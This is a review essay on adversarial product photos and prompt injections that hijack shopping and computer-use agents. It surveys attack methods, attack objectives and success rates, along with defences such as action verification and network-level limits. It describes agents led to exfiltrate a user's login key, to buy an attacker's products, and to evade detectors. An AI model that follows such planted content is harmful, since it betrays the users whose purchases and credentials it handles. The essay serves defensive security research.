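These figures come from the easiest conditions an attacker could have. The altered image was the model's only visual input, and Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar did not require it to survive the compression or resizing that a product photo goes through.

An attacker's control over what a model perceives also varies a great deal between models and methods. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tuned images through the vision encoder alone, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the models they tested. They paired 1,000 photos with random targets and used perturbation budgets from about 13/255 to 51/255. The model described the target image in 41 to 47% of cases for Granite-Vision-3.2-2B,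 26 to 30% for FastVLM-7B, 9 to 25% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and only about 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Spoiling the description was far easier and worked at least 93% of the time on all four, but that is little help to an attacker who wants to sell a particular product.

The low targeted rates may be due to the attack method as much as to the models. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar reached a 66.1% success rate on a version of Qwen2.5-VL with a perturbation budget of 8/255, smaller than any that Zini and colleagues used. The two groups used different image pairs and tests of success, so the comparison is rough, but a model that resists one attack may fail against a better one.

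### Patches that work in one place

The first pixel attacks on agents assumed conditions that a lamp seller doesn't have. VisualWebArena-Adv, by Wu, Shah and colleagues (2025), altered one image on an otherwise unchanged page and targeted the agent's interpretation of the image rather than its click. WebInject, by Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025), altered the whole rendered page. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) put malicious image patches at fixed positions on otherwise harmless pages to make agents output links the attacker chose.

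A recent experiment of this kind shows how much of an attack's strength is lost between the model's reply and what happens on the computer. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to make computer-use agents open a terminal and run a harmful command, such as one that copied the user's private login key, changed a configuration file or deleted a folder of course notes. The agents were doing harmless tasks that took them to a project page or a technical blog containing one image from the attacker. They combined 15 attacker goals, two pages and four user tasks, and ran all 120 combinations on five open-weight models, for 600 cases. They tuned each patch on the same model that they then attacked.

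| Model | Reply contains the target string | Parser accepts the action | Command takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

No command took effect on UI-TARS, although it would rank as the most vulnerable of the five models in a study that checked only their text. Its runs failed because it clicked the wrong places or repeated interface actions. EvoCUA often kept inspecting the page instead of acting, and Aguvis produced explanations or broken fragments of commands. Some of the failures occur because the browser scales, crops and compresses the patch before the model receives it.

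When the attack succeeded, the user might not have noticed anything. One agent visited the page, opened a terminal, copied a file to the attacker's folder and then went back to installing the software the user had asked for.

However, the patch was large, at 700 by 500 pixels (about a million pixel values), and its perturbation budget was about 32/255, four times the one in the linear example. All four user tasks also required the agent to open a terminal, which probably brought the harmful command closer to what it was already doing. The patch worked only at the position where Liu, Sun and colleagues had trained it. It produced the target string in 11 of 12 tests there and in none of the 96 tests at eight nearby positions. This limits the attack for a seller in a product grid, who can't guarantee the patch's position as a website's owner can.

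### Listings that move

WebMirage is the strongest evidence that a seller's thumbnail can work without a fixed position. Han and colleagues tested it on 2,250 tasks, 1,710 of them on 13 public websites, including Amazon, Walmart, Airbnb and the childcare site Care.com, and 540 in a simulated shop. For the public sites, a controlled browser swapped the tuned image into the genuine page on the researchers' own machine. They ran two browser agents on these sites, SeeAct and WebVoyager, each with LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-1.6-34B, MiniCPM-o-8B, Phi-3-Vision-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B. In the simulated shop, they ran two versions of a third agent on a sixth model, CogVLM. One version received a screenshot and a text outline of the page, and the other received a screenshot with labels drawn on it.

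The attack succeeded in 85.4% of attempts on WebVoyager, 90.0% on SeeAct, and 96.2% and 95.8% on the two versions in the simulated shop, averaging 91.9%. Han and colleagues adapted three earlier attacks to the same tasks. Chameleon, which also varies the page during tuning but always aims for the same label, averaged 17.4%. VisualWebArena-Adv reached 8.9 to 15.6%. A written command to click the listing, planted in the page's text, reached 4.8 to 9.6%. The written command poorly represents readable injections in general, because it used one fixed template designed for form filling.

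The tuned images were also selective. When the attacker's listing was visible but irrelevant to the request, agents picked it only 1.8 to 3.0% of the time. Because the photo mostly takes effect when someone is shopping for that kind of product, it would attract fewer complaints than one that hijacked every agent that saw it.

The 91.9% success rate is for new user requests on page layouts that the optimizer had already used. On layouts with a new position or new neighbours, success was 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points lower in retail, accommodation and tutoring, and 5.2 to 8.1 points lower in home services. Chameleon never exceeded 12.5% on such layouts. Han and colleagues then tested further page variations on 420 retail tasks with four suitable listings each. Success was 91.4% when all three other images were new, 85.6% after three changes of position, and 80.0% when both position and neighbours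 varied. When a language model reworded each request in 30 ways, average success fell only from 94.1% to 89.8%.

Home services, such as babysitting, gave the lowest rates throughout, at 69.0 to 80.1% with SeeAct even on familiar layouts. Han and colleagues attribute this to smaller photos and to requests that depend on written attributes such as experience, where a photo has little influence.

These results cover a limited range of models and agents. All six models are small or fairly old, and Qwen2-VL-7B, for instance, has since had several successors. The attack also needs the model's weights and the agent's code, and images tuned on one family of models seldom controlled another. WebMirage targets agents that pick a labelled element. Han and colleagues left out agents that click on coordinates, as Claude does.

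### Redirecting attention instead of the reply

Computer-use agents that click on coordinates are harder to attack by forcing a string, because the right coordinates depend on where the listing appears. Seip and Hein got around this by not choosing a reply at all. When a language model writes a token, its attention layers give a weight to every part of the input, and the weights determine how much each part contributes. Their attack, PRAC, tunes the product photo so that more of this weight falls on it:

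maximize the average of log(attention on the photo ÷ attention on the whole screenshot)

The average covers grid positions, competing products, the attention layers that read the image, and the reply tokens that depend most on it. Seip and Hein expected that an agent attending mostly to one product would tend to choose it. Even on unaltered pages, the models tended to choose the listings that received more attention.

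They built a mock clothing shop that shows five products in a grid and asked each agent to buy, for example, a good T-shirt. They tuned 40 product photos with a budget of 8/255 and placed each one at every position among products the optimizer had not used. For comparison, they printed the words "Choose this product" on the photo, and separately tuned photos to make the model write the reasoning it gives when it picks the product. The rows for single models show results with a general prompt that asks the agent to reason before acting. The last row averages over all five prompts.

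| Model | Unaltered photo | Printed command | Forced string | PRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.5% | 43.2% | 60.2% | 93.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 21.9% | 44.0% | 62.4% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.2% | 23.9% | 78.7% | 97.7% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 21.6% | 35.2% | 59.4% | 75.4% |
| All models and prompts | 20.7% | 35.5% | 61.1% | 83.7% |

With five products, an agent would choose the seller's about 20% of the time without any attack, so the printed command added only about 15 points and PRAC added 63. Kimi-VL tended to pick the first product in the grid, and the tuned photo overrode this tendency while the printed words barely affected it. Seip and Hein left out runs in which the agent made no clear choice. Counting those runs as failures would matter mainly for EvoCUA, where PRAC's result would fall from 75.4% to 65.7%.

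PRAC shows that invisible changes can beat a printed command by a wide margin, but that command was a single sentence nobody had tried to improve. Comparing against an unimproved command can be misleading. In Chen and colleagues' tests of readable text on Qwen3-VL-32B, a plain instruction never produced the tool call they wanted, while wording found through a long search produced it every time. It is still unknown whether invisible changes can beat a command optimized this way.

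Newer and larger models were somewhat harder to steer, but PRAC still worked most of the time. It succeeded 71.5 to 80.3% of the time on Qwen3-VL-32B, depending on the prompt, compared with 92.9% or more on the 2B and 4B versions. On Qwen3.5-9B, where only a quarter of the layers use the kind of attention that PRAC targets, it averaged 66.6%. The photos also worked on versions that other developers had fine-tuned. Success rates stayed within three points of those on the original models for three of the four fine-tuned models, but fell to between 35.0% and 57.8% on Cosmos-Reason2, Nvidia's version of Qwen3-VL. A company that builds its agent on an open-weight model therefore inherits much of the weakness, even if it keeps its own version private. The photos gave no clear advantage on the two closed models that Seip and Hein tried.

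The shop left out prices, and every product on the page satisfied the request. PRAC influenced a choice among acceptable options, which is easier than persuading an agent to break the shopper's forty-dollar limit. Han and colleagues likewise treat the attacker's listing as one of several that could suit the user. Seip and Hein's second test, on a mock booking site, is closer to a real decision because its eight listings showed prices, ratings and room types. Agents there chose the PRAC listing 50.5% of the time on average, against 11.2% with unaltered photos, but the rate was 89.4% on Qwen3-VL and only 25.5% on GLM-4.6V. Neither study shows that a tuned photo can make an agent buy a sixty-dollar lamp for a shopper who set a lower limit.

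### What filters and people can find

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) directly supports the claim that optimized images leave detectors nothing to find. It tested detectors of injected content on attacks against web agents. Some detectors caught attacks with explicit instructions or visible image changes with moderate to high accuracy, but they largely failed when an attack contained no explicit instruction or changed the pixels imperceptibly. The ordinary-looking pop-ups that Zhang and colleagues built benefit from the same weakness, since they contain no suspicious command, and they got past most defences.

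Han and colleagues tried seven existing defences against WebMirage. The accuracy column shows how often the agent still succeeded without an attack. It starts at 100% because they kept only tasks the agent could complete.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| JPEG compression | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Slight blur | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 81.4% | 90.2% |
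| Random noise, 16/255 | 45.7% | 58.5% |
| WebSentinel (looks for injected text) | 86.5% | 98.6% |
| Consistency Check (compares image captions) | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| WebGuard (rates the risk of each action) | 91.9% | 100.0% |

The last three defenses came from work on other kinds of attack and left attack success between 86.5% and 91.9%. WebGuard made no difference, which fits Seip and Hein's point that choosing a product is an ordinary action. Adding noise worked only when the noise was strong enough to ruin many legitimate purchases too.

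Han and colleagues then designed a defence against their own attack. WebMirage has to make the model write a particular label, so they gave every listing a new random six-character label, such as D7F3C9, at each step. On retail tasks, average attack success fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but accuracy without an attack also fell, from 100% to 15.9%. Because the models could hardly select anything, the low attack rate is weak evidence that random labels would protect a working agent. Training models to handle such labels might restore their accuracy, but nobody knows yet whether the protection would remain.

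Warnings in the prompt did little against PRAC. When Seip and Hein added a system prompt that ranks instructions in images below those of the user, the attack's success rate fell by 0.2 to 7.5 points. Asking each agent to reconsider its choice before finalizing it lowered the rate from 93.3% to 66.6% on Qwen3-VL but barely changed it on GLM-4.6V.

The same JPEG setting that left WebMirage with a 75.2% success rate cut PRAC's to between 19.2% and 27.5%, about the rate for unaltered photos. WebMirage had twice the pixel budget, which may explain much of the difference. But attackers can prepare for compression. When Seip and Hein simulated it during tuning, PRAC's success rate under compression recovered to 53.3% on Qwen3-VL, 45.1% on EvoCUA, 34.4% on Kimi-VL and 32.4% on GLM-4.6V. Compressing every screenshot would make this attack much weaker without stopping it, and may also make small text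 harder for the agent to read.

There is less evidence about human reviewers, and most of it comes from Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), whose attack, *MIRAGE*, is unrelated to the phone-app benchmark of the same name. The attacker controls an advertising slot of about 300 by 300 pixels. An image generator redraws the advertisement so that it steers the agent but still looks natural. The optimizer then changes only the darkest pixels, where people notice changes least, by up to 16/255. Tuning took about an hour per image.

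Dai, Ma and colleagues ran 163 tasks on SeeAct with four open-weight models. The pixel attack controlled both the agent's planned action and its choice of element in 90.4% of tasks on LLaVA-1.6, 70.2% on Llama-3.2-11B, 97.2% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 95.6% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Commands printed in the same slot did so in 3.7% to 27.0% of tasks.

They also showed 30 people ten pairs of screenshots each, one with their tuned advertisement and the other with a different attack, and asked which looked malicious. People picked the tuned advertisement in 22 of 300 comparisons. Most of the alternatives were printed commands, fake pop-ups and other conspicuous text, and the participants had to choose one of the two. The tuned image looked less suspicious than these cruder attacks, but the test didn't measure how often a moderator would flag it when checking advertisements one at a time.

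## The case that both are one problem

A printed command and a tuned photo do the same harm to the lamp shopper, because either way a stranger's pixels decide what the agent buys. On the third view, a defence shouldn't have to tell the two apart. Seip and Hein, who built one of the strongest pixel attacks, have since moved toward this view. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) argue that neither training a model to resist injections nor filtering its inputs and outputs can rule out a clever injection getting through. They put the protection in the software around the model instead.

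The argument has three premises. First, readable injections and optimized perturbations blend into each other, so a detector built for one kind will miss attacks that lie in between. Second, attackers will use whichever form a defence leaves open. Third, every attack must end in an action, such as a click or a payment, which software can check without knowing what caused it. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the lamp case comes closest to refuting it.

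### Attacks between words and pixels

A smudged word gives a model vectors that lie further from those of the clean word. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, measured how much this matters. They turned 1,000 harmful requests into pictures of text at twelve type sizes, then told GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B to follow the instructions in the image. They also used a separate embedding model, which turns both pictures and typed text into comparable vectors, to compute a distance for each picture:

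d = ‖ I/‖I‖ − T/‖T‖ ‖

Here, I is the vector for the picture and T is the vector for the same words entered as text. The distance d is zero when the two vectors point the same way. Across type sizes, the models complied more often when d was small, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. At 6 pixels, compliance was 0.3% for GPT-4o and 1.2% for Claude, and on all four models it levelled off at around 10 to 12 pixels. Larger type is also easier to read, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the distance matters.

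Researchers at Cisco, where Balakrishnan and colleagues work, then reduced the distance directly. They took pictures of text that was too small, too blurred or too rotated to work, and tuned the pixels to move each picture's vector closer to that of the typed words. Each pixel could change by at most 12.5% of its range, or about 32/255. They tuned on four embedding models, without access to the models they were attacking. They tested 50 requests that had worked as typed text on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but failed on both as degraded pictures. After tuning, Claude complied with 28% of the heavily blurred requests, and GPT-4o with 16% of those rotated by 90 degrees.

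Tuning cut Claude's empty replies to the 50 blurred pictures from 39 to 14, so much of the gain came from making the text readable to the model. With 6-pixel type, tuning cut GPT-4o's reading failures from 35 to 10, but its refusals rose from 10 to 28, and the attack gained only one success. The pixel changes had made the text readable, and GPT-4o then refused it like any other readable injection.

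Such a picture still looks like a blur to a person, and Cisco expects it to get past text scanners too. It contains words, but the model can read them only because the pixels were tuned, so it falls between the two categories. However, all of these requests were jailbreaks, and the model had no other task. The experiment is therefore evidence of what a model can read, but much weaker evidence of whether an agent would abandon a shopper's request.

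When Balakrishnan and colleagues halved the contrast of 20-pixel text, compliance fell from 18.0% to 14.9% on Claude and from 43.4% to 41.7% on Qwen3-VL, and rose slightly on the other two models. Half-contrast text is still legible to a person who looks for it. Chen and colleagues showed with low-contrast strips that how much further an attacker can fade the words depends on the model.

Resizing can also hide text from people. Suppose an application shrinks each screenshot to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from every block of sixteen. The model then receives only those pixels, about 6% of the total. An attacker who knows the resizing method can make them spell a command and use the rest to show a lamp. A person looking at the full-size image sees a slightly speckled photo of the lamp, while the model receives plain lettering. The attacker can calculate the pattern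 without gradients or any knowledge of the model. The attack mostly fails if the software averages each block, because the words would then also be visible in the full-size image from a distance.

Other attacks contain no words but work like instructions. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* describes such hidden instructions, which weaken as the perturbation gets smaller, and leaves their effect on agents' actions to future research. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) went further in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*. Their altered image changes how the model understands the user's typed request and, like a readable injection, switches it to a different task. They tuned the image against the model's middle layers, where it combines the request with the picture, and got models whose weights they didn't use to carry out the attacker's task 66.36%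 of the time.

In *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) combined optimized pixels and readable injected text in an attack called CrossInject. They tested it on a recipe assistant and a poetry assistant, each running on Qwen2-VL or Phi-3.5-vision. The attack planted a written instruction in a document that the assistant reads, tuned the user's photo toward a picture of the planted task (with a perturbation budget of 16/255), and added an optimized string to the user's command. On the recipe assistant with Qwen2-VL, the planted instruction alone succeeded 25.3% of the time and the full attack 97%. The full attack's success rate fell to 69% without the tuned photo and to 50% without the optimized string. An earlier attack that hid the instruction only in pixels had a 0% success rate in every test.

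The two parts can therefore reinforce each other, and a study that tests each alone may underestimate an attacker who uses both. However, CrossInject is a poor model of the lamp seller because its attacker also edits the user's command. The two threats do blend, but most of the evidence comes from chatbots and simple assistants rather than agents that click.

### Attackers who change form

The best evidence on switching comes from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which tried two checks on the output of an agent's vision model. One compared the output with the page's code. The other asked independent models whether they agreed, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for the code and GPT-5 for the screenshot.

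Foerster and colleagues' readable attack was a fake cookie notice inside an advertising banner. Agents routinely dismiss cookie notices, and a click on this one led to the attacker's site. The code check caught it in simple banners, where the code labels the frame as an advertisement, but missed it in banners whose own code could replace that label. The independent models had trouble blocking fake notices without also blocking real ones. The researchers then tuned the banner's pixels so that the vision model returned plausible reasoning and coordinates that matched the element the agent was looking for, since coordinates on the banner would have exposed the attack. The tuned banner got past the independent models even at a strict setting that raised many false alarms.

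Attackers can also adapt within one form, as Zhang and colleagues did by rewording pop-ups and Seip and Hein did by tuning photos to survive compression. In each of these cases the attackers were researchers whose job was to find the gap. Whether criminals would do the same depends on how much effort or money the next form takes. Seip and colleagues cite a 2026 crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections, so people do plant them, but a single count can't show whether anyone changes method when a defence appears. Designers can reasonably assume that attackers will adapt, but that assumption is a weak basis for predicting next year's attacks.

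### Verifying before acting

Previous studies left open whether a tuned photo could make an agent break a price limit. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, show that it can. They built 200 shopping scenarios from Amazon, eBay and Taobao layouts, each with a cheap item ($10 to $50) and an expensive one ($200 to $2,000). The attacker changes only the expensive item's photo, within 8/255. They tune it to raise the probability that the agent clicks the item and to move the photo's vector toward the average vector of 500 cheap products, so that the picture fits badly with the high price printed beside it. Tuning for clicks alone gave a success rate of 45%, tuning for the shift toward cheap products alone gave 39%, and tuning for both gave 82% on Mobile-Agent-v2, a phone agent running on Qwen-VL-Chat. Without an attack, the agent chose the expensive item 4% of the time.

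In a side test that varied the wording of the request, the attack succeeded about 68% of the time when the user said to buy strictly under $50, 91% when the user wanted something budget-friendly, and 95% when the user asked for the best deal in a hurry. The models tested are old, and the attacker needed to know the page layout in advance, which a marketplace seller usually doesn't know.

Qian and Kang then compared two kinds of defence. Robust-CLIP and AdPO make the model less sensitive to small pixel changes. Qian and Kang's own verify-then-act design leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate module to confirm hard constraints, such as the price, before the agent can act.

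| Defence on Mobile-Agent-v2 | Attack success | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| JPEG compression | 72% | 94% |
| Slight blur | 68% | 92% |
| Robust-CLIP | 58% | 93% |
| AdPO | 53% | 95% |
| Verify-then-act | 12% | 88% |
| Verify-then-act with Robust-CLIP | 9% | 87% |

Verification worked far better than any attempt to clean up the model's perception or make it more robust. It should also work against a printed "best deal" label, since the module checks only the item's price, but Qian and Kang report results for the defences only against their pixel attack.

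Verification also raises the error rate from 4% to 12% when there is no attack. If all errors are equally bad, verification is worthwhile only when the attack appears on more than about one page in ten (0.04 + 0.78p = 0.12 gives p ≈ 0.10). If a hijacked purchase is ten times as bad as an ordinary failure, the threshold drops to roughly one page in ninety. The lower threshold probably applies to an agent that spends a stranger's money. The attacker in this test also made no attempt to fool the verifier. Qian and Kang point out that an attacker could target the text-recognition software that reads the price, so the defense would again have to resist pixel perturbations, though in a smaller component.

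### Comparing the action with the request

Price limits are easy to turn into a rule. For other actions, a guard can check whether the action fits what the user wanted. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeAction, which does this before each action runs. A quick check approves obvious steps, such as opening the email program to send an email, and a slower analysis handles the rest. The slower analysis looks for planted instructions, works out what the action would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the task. If the action fails the analysis, the agent receives an explanation and tries again.

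Ning and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.1 Instant as the guard, on tasks with planted instructions and on ordinary office tasks.

| Agent | Attack success, without → with DeAction | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI CUA | 42% → 4% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

The guard took about 7 seconds of each 28-second step, and the agents kept most of their usefulness. This is good evidence that comparing actions with tasks works when the planted goal is unrelated to the task, as when an agent asked to help with a spreadsheet starts deleting files. The comparison works less well when the attack is disguised, as it was with Zhang and colleagues' ordinary-looking pop-ups. On a set of 2,264 labelled actions, even the best version (with GPT-5.1 Thinking) missed 23% of the bad ones.

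DeAction also depends more on the form of an attack than it seems to. One of its steps inspects the screenshot for suspicious instructions, and the guard model takes images as input, so a perturbation tuned against both the agent and the guard might mislead both. Ning and colleagues didn't test such a perturbation.

### Fixing the plan before the page loads

A stricter design keeps untrusted content away from the part of the system that decides what to do. Foerster and colleagues use two models. A planner reads only the user's request and writes the whole program in advance, with branches for whatever the screen might show. A second model looks at the screen and gives the program the information it needs, such as where the search box is, but can't change the program. No injection, whatever its form, can add a step the planner didn't write, a property called control-flow integrity.

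The difficulty is writing a plan without seeing the screen. The average desktop plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for plans in a simulated office with fixed tools. Of the 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unaided, it completed 31 under a fixed plan in one attempt and 62 when allowed five attempts.

A fixed plan also lets the attacker choose among its branches. If the plan contains "dismiss the cookie notice", a fake notice can send the agent down that branch and onto another site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured it on tasks ranging from bank transfers to changes in medication doses. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent running on UI-TARS-1.5-7B and 89.5% of the time against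 a plan-first agent that added GPT-5 as planner, so fixing the plan gave little protection by itself against this kind of attack.

Before the agent sees any page, their remedy, COBRA, limits which sites each branch may contact, which operations it may request there and what values it may send. A program between the agent and the network then checks every outgoing request. The program doesn't look at the screen, so neither injected text nor optimized pixels can influence it directly. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the benchmark and kept 97% of the plan-first agent's usefulness. Zingrillo and colleagues designed the benchmark around the properties that COBRA enforces, so the perfect score is less surprising than it looks. On WASP, an older benchmark by other researchers, COBRA was given a description of each site's operations and stopped all 19 attacks that it could check at the network.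 Without those descriptions, it could only restrict which sites the agent contacted, and all 14 attacks that stayed on the same site succeeded. Few marketplaces publish such descriptions, so COBRA would probably not stop the lamp seller's attack, which never leaves the marketplace.

With five attempts per task, Claude Sonnet 5 still completed considerably fewer of the 361 desktop tasks inside COBRA (38.8%) than as an ordinary agent (51.0%).

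Seip and colleagues recover some of that ability by letting the planner see part of the screen. Their system, SA-CUA, starts with the whole screen masked and uncovers only the regions that the site's operator controls. The agent can use a value from a masked region if it passes an independent test. Suppose a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. A component that hasn't seen the post works out from trusted sources which name to expect, and a fixed rule compares the two. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get a name of their own accepted. With Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of tasks on one benchmark, compared with 18.5% for Foerster and colleagues' design, and no attack succeeded.

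### When the attacker's lamp fits the request

A simple rule can enforce the shopper's forty-dollar limit and stop the purchase of a sixty-dollar lamp, provided it gets the price from somewhere the seller can't alter. But Zingrillo and colleagues note that some checkout requests contain item numbers but no total. COBRA then has to read the price off the screen, where an advertisement or a review can imitate it.

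Now suppose the seller cuts the price of a flimsy lamp to $39, while an honest seller offers a better one for $30. A tuned photo or a planted review leads the agent to choose the flimsy lamp. The agent opens the listing, puts the lamp in the basket and pays. The purchase still meets the shopper's request for a desk lamp under $40.

Comparing this action with the request won't reveal anything wrong. Ning and colleagues define an acceptable action so that alignment "does not require optimality". They have to, because a guard that rejected every second-best click would stop agents from working at all. WebGuard, which rates the risk of each action, made no difference to WebMirage. In *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of injections against web agents, an attack counts as a success when a planted review gets the agent to buy the attacker's product, but the purchase alone doesn't count as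 a departure from the task.

Catching the bad lamp requires a different measure. *CAVEAT* (2026) scores a shopping agent on whether it buys the best product for the user from a full catalogue, which also exposes agents that stop searching too soon. This works in a benchmark because the designers know the right answer. A guard on a real marketplace would have to find the best lamp itself, using the same photos and reviews the agent reads.

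Plan-first designs help to the extent that the shopper's wishes reduce to numbers. A planner could write "take the cheapest lamp with at least four stars" before any page loads, and ordinary code would choose the lamp. The photo could then affect the choice only by making the vision model misread a price or a rating. But "a nice lamp for a small desk" doesn't reduce to numbers, so the choice depends on the photos. SA-CUA's independent test has the same limit, because trusted sources can confirm the name of a known software package but not which of twelve unfamiliar lamps the shopper would like.

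The remaining option is for the agent to check with the shopper. In a design from *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a second model reads only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, and judges whether the information shows that the product meets the concern. If it doesn't, the agent can at most ask the shopper to confirm. This would catch a listing that contains too little information, but would do less against a seller who writes a convincing description, because the seller supplies the evidence that the second model judges. Seip and colleagues also warn that people who get too many such requests start approving them without reading them.

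So the third premise needs narrowing. Software can check an action against conditions that the user has stated and that a trustworthy source can settle, but it can't check taste. In the lamp case, the checks still limit the loss. An agent that can contact only the marketplace and spend only forty dollars can be misled by either kind of image into buying a bad lamp, but it can't send the shopper's bank details anywhere else.

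### Different costs, different remedies

Critics object that treating the two attacks as one problem is a poor guide to spending a limited budget, because they differ in who can carry them out. Anyone can type a sentence into a listing, whereas Qian and Kang's perturbed photos each took about 45 seconds to make on a data-centre GPU and needed an open model to tune on. Seip and Hein's perturbed photos did hardly better than unaltered ones on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano. A company whose agent runs on a closed model may therefore face plenty of injected text and few effective perturbations, and should spend more on defending against the text.

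The remedies also differ, and specialized ones can work with little loss of accuracy. In Qian and Karg's table, AdPO, a defence aimed at pixels, removed 29 points of attack success for one point of accuracy, while verification removed 70 points for eight. AdPO therefore removed more attack success per point of accuracy lost. A developer who treats everything as untrusted content might skip it.

The reply is that a simple defence that leaves 53% of attacks working needs others behind it. Knowing the form of an attack helps a developer decide what to train against first and makes successful attacks rarer. Limits on sites, spending and data restrict the damage a successful attack can do, and they still do so when the developer has guessed wrong about the form or when it falls somewhere between words and pixels. This argument is persuasive for stolen credentials and unwanted payments, where a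 rule can state what must not happen. It is much less persuasive for the $39 lamp, because the limits permit the purchase. The shopper's only protection there is a model that is hard to sway, so it matters again what might sway it.

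## Do perturbations made on open models work on closed ones?

If the shopper's agent runs on GPT, Claude or Gemini, the lamp seller has to tune the photo on open models and rely on the effect transferring to the closed one. In experiments from 2026, photos tuned this way made closed models describe the wrong thing in most attempts, but trying to make them issue an exact command almost never worked.

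### Matching a target picture in several encoders

The white-box attacks on browser agents mostly raised the probability of chosen words in the model's reply. Attacks on closed models usually target the output of vision encoders instead, as Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar did when they made a dog look like a cat. The lamp seller picks a target photo, such as one of the brass lamp that shoppers keep asking for, and adjusts the pixels of the plain lamp's photo until each encoder gives the two photos vectors that point in nearly the same direction.

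Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, write this as an optimization over several encoders at once:

maximize (1/M) × [sim(E₁(x + δ), E₁(t)) + … + sim(E_M(x + δ), E_M(t))], with |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel

Here x is the seller's photo, t is the target picture, δ is the pixel change and E₁ to E_M are the open encoders. The function sim is usually cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. After the optimization, the seller uploads the altered photo and has no further influence.

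Averaging over several encoders discourages changes that work on only one of them. Suppose one pixel change raises the similarity by 0.30 in one encoder and has no effect in four others, while another raises it by 0.10 in all five. The average increases are 0.06 and 0.10, so the optimization favors the second change. The seller hopes that an image that misleads all five encoders will also mislead a sixth that nobody outside the company has seen.

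Much of the recent progress comes from refining this method. A single vector for a whole picture captures its main subject but loses most of the detail. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, therefore also match groups of image patches to corresponding groups in the target. (MLLMs, or multimodal large language models, take images as well as text.) A group with no good counterpart, such as plain background, counts for less. They also tune the perturbation on brightened, darkened and tinted copies of the photo, because a closed service may process images in ways the attacker can't see. In a test on 100 picture pairs, average success on six closed models fell from 85.5% to 67.5% without the altered copies and to 69.2% without the patch matching.

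In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) separate coarse structure from fine detail and match the fine detail in the patch vectors, since the whole-picture vector already covers the coarse structure. They also smooth each gradient before using it, on the theory that its finest patterns are specific to one encoder and won't help against another. Their method outperformed the strongest earlier attack by 12.3 percentage points on Claude Opus 4.6 and 10.0 on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

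### Steering a description

Jia and colleagues report the most complete results on recent closed models. They paired 1,000 photos with 1,000 random target pictures and tuned each photo with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The five open models used for tuning were three versions of CLIP, the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. Each closed model then described the altered photo, and separately the target picture, in at most 25 words. GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success.

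| Closed model | Best earlier attack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
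| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The lower five rows come from an August 2026 follow-up, in which Jia and colleagues compared their attack with only the two strongest earlier ones. The attacks worked somewhat less well on GPT-5.6 than on GPT-5.5, and about as well on the newer Claude and Gemini models as on their predecessors.

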